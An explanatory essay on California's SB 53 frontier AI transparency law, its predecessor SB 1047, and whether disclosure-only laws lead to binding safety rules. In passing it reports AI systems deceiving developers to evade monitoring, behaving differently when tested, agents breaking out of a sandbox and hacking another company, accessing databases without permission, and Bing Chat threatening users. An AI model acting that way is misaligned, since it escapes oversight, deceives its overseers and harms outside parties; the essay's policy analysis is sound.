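# Can transparency-only AI laws lead to binding rules?

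## What is a transparency-only AI law, and what does SB 53 require?

A transparency-only AI law requires companies that build AI systems to publish or report information about them, but does not set a minimum level of safety. The leading example is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of the largest AI models and covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A large developer must publicly explain how it handles these risks and report certain accidents to the state. It does not have to show that a model is safe enough to release, because the law does not define how safe a model must be.

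SB 53 is legally binding because California can take a developer to court for breaking it. The dispute is over whether transparency-only laws like this one lead to binding rules about the safety of the AI systems themselves. That depends on whether disclosure changes what firms do, whether it produces evidence that could be used to write a rule, and whether legislatures act on that evidence. A law could do well on one of these questions and badly on the others, though people often treat them as the same question.

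### Kinds of rule

Food law has an example of each kind. A nutrition label is a disclosure duty. The manufacturer may use as much sugar as it likes if the label states the amount correctly. A requirement that restaurants record fridge temperatures and cleaning times is a process rule, which governs how a firm does its work. An inspector can fault a restaurant for a missing record even if nobody fell ill. A ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, which limits what a firm may make or sell, however good its labels and records are.

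Rules also differ in how precisely they specify what a firm must do. A firm can work out in advance whether it complies with a precise rule, such as a ban on a named dye or a duty to log the fridge temperature every four hours. A standard is a general duty, such as "sell only food that is fit to eat" or "keep adequate records", and courts or officials decide what it requires case by case. Process rules and substantive rules can each take either form.

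A precise substantive rule for AI might forbid releasing any model that scores above a set threshold on a named test of how much it helps people make pathogens. A substantive standard might only require developers to take reasonable care. A legislature can write the standard while knowing fairly little about the technology, but it cannot write the precise rule until somebody has worked out the test and the threshold. This is why so much of the argument over SB 53 is about evidence.

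### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 grew out of a stricter bill that failed. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 1047's requirements in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the later bill for a hearing on 11 September 2025. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and the bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have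 issued guidance and updated the bill's scope. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for repeat offences.

SB 1047 contained substantive rules. Its shutdown duty was fairly precise, while its ban on "unreasonable" risk set a standard that the Board and the courts would have had to define.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so strict duties would apply to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. In the same message he wrote that California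 could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that bad actors must face clear and enforceable consequences, so he was not rejecting binding rules as such. Broadband Breakfast, in *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), attributed the veto to objections from the tech industry.

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose final report in June 2025 recommended transparency partly to build up evidence. Wiener amended SB 53 in July to incorporate the group's findings, as MultiState described in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Tran (2025) reported in *Governing Frontier AI* that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against SB 53 and that Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly, though several prominent opponents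 of SB 1047 praised the new bill as more balanced. The Senate gave its final approval on 13 September 2025, by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

Newsom's objection about evidence shaped the new law more than his other objections did. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues. In a joint letter on the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that small firms can also build dangerous models. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 mainly in what it requires developers to do.

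### What the statute requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a person or firm that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the bill's duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous calendar year.

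The law's subject is catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must involve either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
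- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. The law does not cover bias, small-scale fraud or job losses.

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe an approach to each of ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside testers, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks from its own internal use of its models. The California Legislature did not prescribe these approaches. The developer must review the framework once a year and publish any materially changed version,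 with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and contact details. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps it took under its framework. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

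Some information goes to the government alone. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. Where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights, and death or injury results;
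- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can occur without harming anyone, so it is the most likely to produce early warnings. Developers do not have to tell the state about near misses of the other kinds. For example, they need not report a theft of model weights if they contain it before anyone is harmed.

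Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports through a records request.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter goes beyond disclosure by firms and protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop these employees from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear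 and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the disclosure duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that skips its transparency report or hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty.

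The statute also provides for regular reports to the legislature:

| Who reports | On what | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Critical safety incidents, anonymised and aggregated | Every year from 1 January 2027 |
| Attorney General | Whistleblower reports, anonymised and aggregated | Every year from 1 January 2027 |
| Department of Technology | Whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" | By 1 January 2027, then every year |

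Tran described the third of these as a feedback loop through which the law can adapt. The loop is narrow, because the Department of Technology advises on who the law should cover, and no agency is assigned to recommend what those developers should have to do. The statute also sets no date or trigger for a later safety rule. In its findings, the legislature wrote that "additional legislation may be needed", but it was referring to models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier.

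### How it binds a developer

SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties. For example, two large imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, have each just finished a model of about the same strength.

Alder's strict framework commits it to hold back any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons until an outside laboratory has spent thirty days trying to break the safeguards. Its new model crosses that threshold, but when a rival announces a launch, Alder releases the model after ten days of testing. Alder has failed to comply with its own framework, so the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If Alder knowingly claims in its transparency report that it followed the framework, it commits a second violation, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. Both are violations whether or not the model is actually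 dangerous.

Birch's two-page framework covers all ten topics. On thresholds, it states that senior staff judge each model on its merits, and on outside testers, that the company uses them when it sees fit. Birch releases its model with no outside test and no added safeguards, and truthfully reports that senior staff looked at it and approved it. Because Birch followed its framework and misled nobody, it has done nothing wrong on the face of the statute, although its model may be the more dangerous of the two.

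The Attorney General might be able to seek a penalty over Birch's framework itself. The penalty also applies to a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a court might find that two pages of generalities do not describe an approach. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the duty narrowly in September 2025. It said that developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. On that reading, a developer can comply by stating that it has no fixed thresholds.

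Alder could also have stayed within the law by deleting the 30-day promise before the launch and publishing the new version with a justification. The statute does not specify what counts as a good justification, and it allows 30 days for publication, so the public might have learned of the change only after the release.

A comparable law for restaurants would require each kitchen to post its own hygiene rules and follow them. An inspector could fine a restaurant that promised to scrub the floor nightly and missed a night, but not the one next door that promised to scrub it "as needed". A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first restaurant to promise less. The restaurant would still have a reason to promise more, because customers, journalists, employees and rivals could compare the two sets of rules. Under SB 53, an employee at Birch could also report a serious danger to the Attorney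 General with legal protection, even though Birch had followed its framework, but the law would not let the Attorney General stop the release.

### What the legislature took out

The bill was stronger in July 2025. An earlier analysis from that month by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), set out amendments that Wiener had accepted, including yearly audits by independent third parties. The committee wrote that the bill's aims "will necessarily require third-party verification", and it delayed the audits until 2030 so that a market of qualified auditors could grow. The audit requirement was gone by September, and that month's analysis lists its removal first among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

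| Matter | Version agreed in July 2025 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Power to change who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public, on the developer's website | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
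| Unauthorised access to model weights | Reportable in every case | Reportable if death or injury results |
| Model first reaches the developer's own danger threshold | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Reasons for the decision to release a model | Part of the transparency report | Not required |
| False or misleading statements | Banned | Banned, except for reasonable statements in good faith |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, for a repeated, knowing and dangerous violation | $1 million per violation |
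| Whistleblower protection | Includes contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees with risk duties only |
| City and county rules on catastrophic AI risk | Still allowed | Pre-empted, if adopted since 1 January 2025 |

A few other changes made the bill stricter. The July text required a developer to write, implement and publish a safety protocol, and the signed law adds that the developer must "comply with" it. Smaller frontier developers, whom the July text left out, now have to publish basic transparency reports. The maximum fine for minor breaches also rose. Under the July text, a developer that unknowingly committed a violation that endangered nobody would have faced a fine of at most $10,000, and would have had 30 days to fix the violation before being fined. The trade groups that wrote to the committee called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive.

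Together, though, the cuts greatly limit what anyone can learn from the law. Without audits, the state depends on developers' own accounts of whether they followed their frameworks. The narrower definition of an incident excludes many events that would have served as warnings, and outside researchers cannot study the assessments of internal use because they are confidential. Broadband Breakfast reported in February 2026 that Wiener expected audit requirements could return under California's next governor, and that he thought it was too soon to judge the law.

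### The two arguments

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, described SB 53 as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures", with requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. This hopeful view of a law with so few fixed requirements underlies the stepping-stone argument. According to that argument, legislators will learn from frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports which dangers are real and which safeguards work, and can then write precise binding rules that opponents will find harder to dismiss as guesswork.

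Critics argue that a disclosure law takes the place of the binding rules it was supposed to lead to, which is known as the substitution argument. They say legislators can tell voters they have dealt with the problem, companies can point to a law they already obey, and pressure for anything stricter fades.

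## Why gather evidence before writing precise rules?

A legislature that regulates a new technology early has little evidence to work from, so its measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for more evidence, the harm may already have happened. With AI, capabilities may also jump suddenly, leaving no time to prepare. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with a group of 96 experts, named this the "evidence dilemma".

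*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the final report of Newsom's expert group. To ease the dilemma, it recommended laws that generate evidence through public disclosure, incident reports and access for outside researchers, so that legislators can make better-informed decisions later. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly had already argued for starting with mandatory disclosures in his essay *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023).

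### The premises

AI developers know more about their models than the state does because they run the tests, watch the models in use and see failures that never reach the public. Bommasani and colleagues compared this with what the oil industry knew about climate change. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute, a trade group, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Researchers at ExxonMobil later forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. In 1980 the trade group published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after its own task force had heard an engineer warn that climate change could halt world economic growth. Bommasani and colleagues argued that independent assessment of the industry's research would have helped governments make better decisions. They added that they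 were not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

Nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues called existing tests "nascent and ad hoc". Researchers had no common way to measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Models could also often detect a test, so they might pass it and then behave differently in use. A year later, Bailey (2026) wrote in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that the United States still had no reliable way to measure the risk from frontier AI, no agreed process for acting on it and no institution built to do either.

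A precise rule that turns out to be wrong does damage and is hard to remove. Critics of SB 1047 feared that its fixed threshold for training computation would become obsolete, so that the law would cover routine development and miss smaller models that reached dangerous capabilities more efficiently (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They had a point, because within months of the veto developers were improving their models by having them do more computation while answering a question, which a training threshold does not count. The Chinese company DeepSeek also showed that a given level of performance could be reached with less computation than before. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) points out that any attempt to define a "frontier" model faces the same difficulty, because a definition that is too broad burdens fairly harmless models.

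Bad rules last partly because people build on them. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compared quick legal fixes to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make later changes to the code harder. They mainly criticized governments for stretching old laws to cover new technology, but a hasty new law could create the same problem. They wanted Congress to set up an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing as well as transparency, and did not conclude that governments should wait.

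Disclosure rules give legislators information they lack, at little cost to companies. If a legislature makes the wrong companies publish a safety plan, those companies do some needless paperwork, whereas a mistaken ban on releasing models could keep useful products off the market. Policy analysts therefore call disclosure a low-regret measure. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues required that any measure cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely. Transparency came first on their list of areas that met the test.

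This last premise is the weakest, because disclosures that take little effort to produce tend to be less useful. Birch's two-page framework takes almost no effort to write, but it gives the state almost no information. Disclosures that let officials compare developers would need common tests and definitions, which somebody has to work out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly pointed out that OpenAI's proposals for a federal law listed comparable transparency reports and outside audits without stating the prerequisites they depend on. The problem also arises with social media. *My Senate Testimony About Platform Transparency* (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2022) supported mandatory disclosure because it could show which regulations would help, but warned that getting the details right would be "picky, time-consuming, in-the-weeds, and iterative".

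Even if all these premises hold, they show only that a disclosure law is a sensible first step. A legislature might receive excellent evidence and not act on it.

### Why not pass a standard in the meantime?

A legislature that cannot yet write a precise rule could still pass a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care. The classic analysis of this choice is *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow, which distinguishes the two by timing. Under a rule, lawmakers decide what the law requires before people act, for example by setting a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Under a standard, a court decides afterwards whether a driver's speed was excessive. Someone has to work out what speed is safe in either case, but the choice affects who does so and how many times.

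A precise rule takes more work to write than a general standard, because lawmakers must do the research in advance, but it is then easier to follow and enforce. Under a standard, people have to predict what a court would decide, and each court has to look into the question again. Kaplow concluded that rules do better when the same kind of conduct happens often, since one piece of research then serves thousands of cases. When cases are rare and differ from one another, standards do better, because lawmakers writing rules would waste effort on questions that hardly ever come up.

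A handful of companies release frontier AI models and each release is different, which favours a standard. But a court usually applies a standard after somebody has been harmed, which is little use against a disaster that kills thousands of people. Kaplow's account helps explain why a disclosure law is attractive. Such a law makes companies hand over part of the research that a rule would need, so the rule becomes easier to write. It would also make a standard easier to apply, since a judge could compare one developer's precautions with its rivals'.

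Not knowing enough about tests is a good reason to object to a pass mark, but a weaker reason to object to a duty of care. Still, opponents of SB 1047's ban on "unreasonable" risk could fairly reply that in 2024 neither a developer nor a judge could have said with much confidence what "unreasonable" meant, and that a developer facing large penalties would want to know.

### What advocates expect to come next

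Supporters of gathering evidence first differ on what should come next. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California Report, and sixteen co-authors had made an earlier version of the case for evidence first in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They thought a "highly committal" policy should have to meet a high standard of evidence, but did not say how much evidence would be enough. They also called for research into how much risk AI adds to that already posed by existing technology.

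The California Report was less cautious. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence includes predictions, simulations and comparisons with past cases as well as harm that has already occurred. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. They also warned that the chance to set rules does not last. Their example was the internet, whose designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student's experimental program spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted the student, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained as the network became commercial. Although the report argues for learning first, the lesson of this example is that early inaction can be as hard to undo as an early mistake.

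Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave perhaps the clearest account of how transparency laws could lead to more targeted rules in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought lawmakers should start with transparency laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which he hoped would show over time how likely and how severe the risks are. He argued that later laws could then target the specific dangers this evidence revealed, with less collateral damage, and that very strong evidence would justify correspondingly strong rules.

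Anthropic has since proposed a second step. In June 2026, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the company called for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development, because AI systems might soon be able to build better versions of themselves. It later sent members of Congress a draft federal bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. Developers would have to test their models for serious risks, and outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review them. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and if that harm would exceed the thresholds SB 53 uses for catastrophic risk.

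Baker Botts, a law firm, noted that the draft borrows California's language. A definition written for a disclosure law would therefore determine when a court may stop a release. This partly supports the stepping-stone argument. But the draft reuses SB 53's wording, not evidence that SB 53 produced, and "foreseeable" risk is still a standard rather than a precise rule. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

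OpenAI describes a different role for states in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*. Under its approach, which it calls "reverse federalism," states try out and refine a common legal framework, and Congress then adopts it for the whole country. On this account, states mainly produce agreement among legislatures. By that standard, SB 53 could succeed if Congress copied it, even if nobody had learned which safeguards work.

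Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, Bailey called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up (*Regulating the Frontier*, October 2026). A year of good data can fix a lack of evidence, but if the problem is speed, a precise rule that fits the evidence in 2027 may be out of date in 2028, and the same objection will apply to every later attempt. Anyone who relies on this argument needs to explain when it would be right to take a second step, or accept that regulation may never go beyond disclosure.

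Some of the people behind the California Report were firmer about this in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published that November with Scott Singer as lead writer. It states that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". By then, it notes, models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission, so some risks that had been hypothetical were now documented. The report describes SB 53's approach as "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check. The law as signed relies much more on trust than on verification, because the legislature removed the independent audits before passing it.

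### When is it worth waiting?

A worked example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether the second step happens. The numbers are the yearly benefit to the public, minus costs, over ten years.

A government could pass a crude safety rule now. The rule would stop some dangerous releases and delay some harmless ones, for a net benefit of 30 a year, or 300 over a decade. Alternatively, the government could require only disclosure in the first year, for a net loss of 2, and use what it learns to write a precise rule worth 62 a year. That rule would be worth 558 over the remaining nine years, for a total of 556 over the decade after subtracting the first year's loss.

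Disclosure first looks far better only because the example assumes that the second rule will pass. If the chance of that is *p*, the expected value of disclosure first is 558*p* − 2, which exceeds 300 only if *p* is above about 54%. The precise rule is therefore worth waiting for only if it is more likely than not to pass, even though it is more than twice as good as the crude one.

The government could also pass the crude rule now and require disclosure alongside it. The crude rule is worth 300, and subtracting 2 for the disclosure leaves 298. If the government later replaces the crude rule with the precise one, it gains an extra 32 a year for nine years, or 288. If the chance of that revision is *r*, the expected value is 298 + 288*r*.

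| Course of action | No chance of a precise rule | 50% chance | 80% chance | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude rule only | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Disclosure first | −2 | 277 | 444 | 556 |
| Crude rule and disclosure | 298 | 442 | 528 | 586 |

Doing both beats disclosure alone in every column, since the public has some protection in the meantime. That could change if passing the crude rule makes the precise one less likely. Legislators might feel they had dealt with the issue, and companies that had paid to comply with the old rule might defend it. Suppose the precise rule would have an 80% chance of passing without the crude rule. Disclosure alone is then better only if the crude rule would cut that chance below about 51%. The crude rule could also make the precise one more likely, because an agency that already enforces a rule has staff and experience, and amending a law may be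 easier than passing one.

Members of Congress faced a version of this choice in 2026. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined a disclosure system similar to SB 53's with regular audits by licensed outside bodies. In exchange, it would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Transformer reported that some safety advocates thought the trade was worthwhile because it would start building federal capacity immediately, while others objected that states could no longer tighten their own laws. In the example's terms, they disagreed about how the bill would affect *r*.

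The 54% figure also depends on how long the learning takes. If the government needs three years of disclosure at 2 a year, only seven years remain for the precise rule, and its chance of passing has to exceed about 71% to justify waiting. One year is optimistic for SB 53, since the state's first summary of incidents is not due until a year after the law took effect, and nobody has promised a bill to follow it. But if the precise rule were worth 90 a year instead of 62, a 37% chance would justify a one-year wait.

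The chance of a strong second law is hard to estimate, but disclosure measures do seem easier to pass. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* considers the situation in Washington after the November 2026 midterms. He thought a strong AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but that it would be pretty hard to get the 67 Senate and 290 House votes needed to override a presidential veto. He saw signs that mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protections might attract veto-proof majorities. If he is right, passing a disclosure law would be little evidence that a stronger law could pass later.

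#### If the crude rule does harm

The example so far assumes that the crude rule benefits the public, which advocates of waiting often doubt. Suppose the rule has an even chance of fitting the technology badly, and that a bad fit makes it worth −40 a year to the public instead of 30. Its expected value is then −5 a year, or −50 over the decade. Disclosure first is now the better choice whatever the chance of a second rule, since it loses at most 2. Adding the crude rule to disclosure also no longer helps, unless it makes the precise rule more likely.

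This result assumes that the government cannot repeal a bad rule. If a year of disclosure showed whether the crude rule fitted, and the legislature repealed a rule that did not fit, the combined course would be worth 128 even if no precise rule ever passed. The case for waiting therefore depends on bad rules being hard to repeal as well as harmful. A legislature can make a rule easier to repeal by giving it a review date.

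#### If the waiting year carries a risk of disaster

Suppose the crude rule is again worth 30 a year, but each year without any safety rule brings a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster that causes a loss of 10,000. Either rule would prevent the disaster, so each year without a rule carries an expected loss of 100. Waiting one year for a precise rule that is certain to arrive still beats the crude rule alone, by 456 to 300. But if the precise rule never arrives, the public stays exposed for the whole decade, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of getting it is at least about 89%, up from 54% without the disaster risk. If the disaster would cause a loss of 30,000, the crude rule is better than waiting even when the precise rule is certain.

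Doing both avoids this loss, so people who worry most about catastrophe tend to want some substantive rule right away. Their case depends on the crude rule working. If the crude rule would prevent only one such disaster in ten, and the precise rule would do no better, the expected loss from an unprotected year falls to 10 and the required chance falls to about 62%. Newsom made this kind of argument when he complained that SB 1047 might create a false sense of security.

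### Ignorance as a reason to act

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguished substantive regulation from process regulation, in which they included disclosure duties. They are AI researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. They argued that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they considered it a reason to adopt process rules now, because these rules produce the missing understanding.

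Computing power is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, but how much this matters depends on what the law does. If a law bans certain releases above a computing threshold, the flaw is serious, and legislators would need to weigh benefits and harms carefully and adjust the threshold over time. If the law only makes developers register their models, a few companies fill in forms unnecessarily, a burden that Casper and colleagues considered practically negligible next to the risks.

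A February 2025 paper listed fifteen measures that a government could adopt without first deciding which AI risks are real. These include registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, documenting shutdown procedures and having independent bodies assess risks. By the paper's count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen and the United States, at federal level, only one. SB 53 has since brought versions of about half of them into California law, but not independent risk assessment or model registration.

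#### Why existing evidence is slanted

Companies control much of the evidence, which gave Casper and colleagues another reason not to wait for it to build up by itself. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, which other developers could have learned from.

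Some harms are also easier to study than others. Researchers can easily spot a model that insults a group of people, and developers can train it not to. They have more trouble finding subtler prejudice in the words and ideas the model associates with that group, and this prejudice often remains. The tests may also not measure what their names suggest. Casper and colleagues cited a review of safety benchmarks that found many mostly tracked a model's general ability.

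A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and those flights made engineers more willing to dismiss warnings. A legislature that required observed harm before acting would have had no reason to act until the tenth flight failed.

The law can make the problem worse, because lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers they discover, in case an opponent uses the document in court. So a company that looks hard for risks and records them may be worse off than one that doesn't look. Casper and colleagues concluded that voluntary disclosure will tend to be selective, and that governments should require documentation and expose it to outside scrutiny. They also proposed letting courts compare a developer's records with those of its peers, which would penalise a company for doing less than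 its rivals. SB 53 has no such provision, so it leaves in place some of the incentive to write down as little as possible.

Cofone (2026) argued in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that the providers of AI systems, rather than regulators, are increasingly setting the standards for judging those systems. A rule based on such standards could be precise and still reflect what companies already found convenient.

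#### Calls for more evidence as a delaying tactic

Casper and colleagues also argued that industries have called for better evidence to delay regulation, in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, companies funded research that cast doubt on the danger and then cited that doubt. Congress also passed a weak tobacco labelling law that displaced stronger state measures. To show how similar the language can be, Casper and colleagues printed statements from a 1965 hearing on smoking and a 1990 paper on climate next to a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and invited readers to guess which was which.

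They applied this suspicion to the 2024 article by Bommasani and his co-authors. Five of the seventeen, including a vice-president at Meta and founders of several AI firms, had ties to companies that the article did not list. Its publishers later added a note that some authors had other affiliations, without naming them. Ziosi and the other contributors to the Carnegie report of November 2026 were more open. They disclosed that one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had also co-led the California Report, now works at Anthropic. One of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined Cal OES. These moves illustrate how few experts in this field are entirely independent of the organisations concerned, though they do not make the analysis wrong.

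#### The slippery slope

Some opponents of disclosure laws object that once the state has the information, it will use it to justify substantive rules and lawsuits. Supporters who see these laws as a stepping stone hope for the same progression. Casper and colleagues granted that regulation does sometimes expand over time, but replied that process rules would not make later rules inevitable. If stricter laws followed, they argued, it would be because policymakers found the information persuasive, and a democratic society should not need protection from information about the products it uses.

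That is a good answer to the objection, but it also weakens the hope that disclosure will lead to binding rules. If nothing follows automatically, binding rules depend on legislators reading the evidence, being persuaded by it and having the votes. Casper and colleagues gave strong reasons to collect evidence, but much weaker reasons to expect anyone to act on it.

#### The reply

Advocates of evidence-based policy can reply that much of this criticism does not apply to them. The California Report counts simulations and well-founded predictions as evidence, so it does not ask legislators to wait for deaths before acting. The 2024 article set a high bar for evidence only for highly committal policies, and it too called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry. The two sides therefore largely agree on disclosure.

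Supporters of gathering evidence first can also question the comparison with tobacco. By the 1960s, several large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer and the tobacco companies' own research had confirmed it, so the industry was denying what it knew. With frontier AI, independent experts still disagree about how likely the gravest harms are. A demand for more evidence can be a delaying tactic or a fair request, and the only way to tell which is to examine what is known about the particular risk.

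The best argument for gathering evidence first is that if the available evidence is slanted, a substantive rule based on it will be slanted too. A legislature that set a pass mark today would probably have to use the benchmarks that Casper and colleagues criticise, which would give those benchmarks the force of law. Casper and colleagues could accept this and still favour a broad duty of care in the meantime, because it would not depend on any particular benchmark. The two camps disagree about how much damage such a duty would do while the evidence is being gathered, and neither has measured it.

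## What evidence has SB 53 produced, and could precise rules be built on it?

SB 53's first year produced published frameworks, an unknown number of confidential filings and an unplanned test of the duty to report incidents. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test and hacked another company, and a California official said the law did not oblige OpenAI to report it. Legislators have since learned about such events mostly from the hacked company, OpenAI's statements and an investigation by the Attorney General.

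### What developers have published

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, so a promise that appears only in that older policy may not bind the company under SB 53. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed a similar law. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes OpenAI's framework as voluntary and designed to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois.

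According to the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. The index, cited in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, is an assessment of nine leading AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. SB 53 allows such changes, but a legislator could still learn from a series of them which promises companies find hard to keep under competition.

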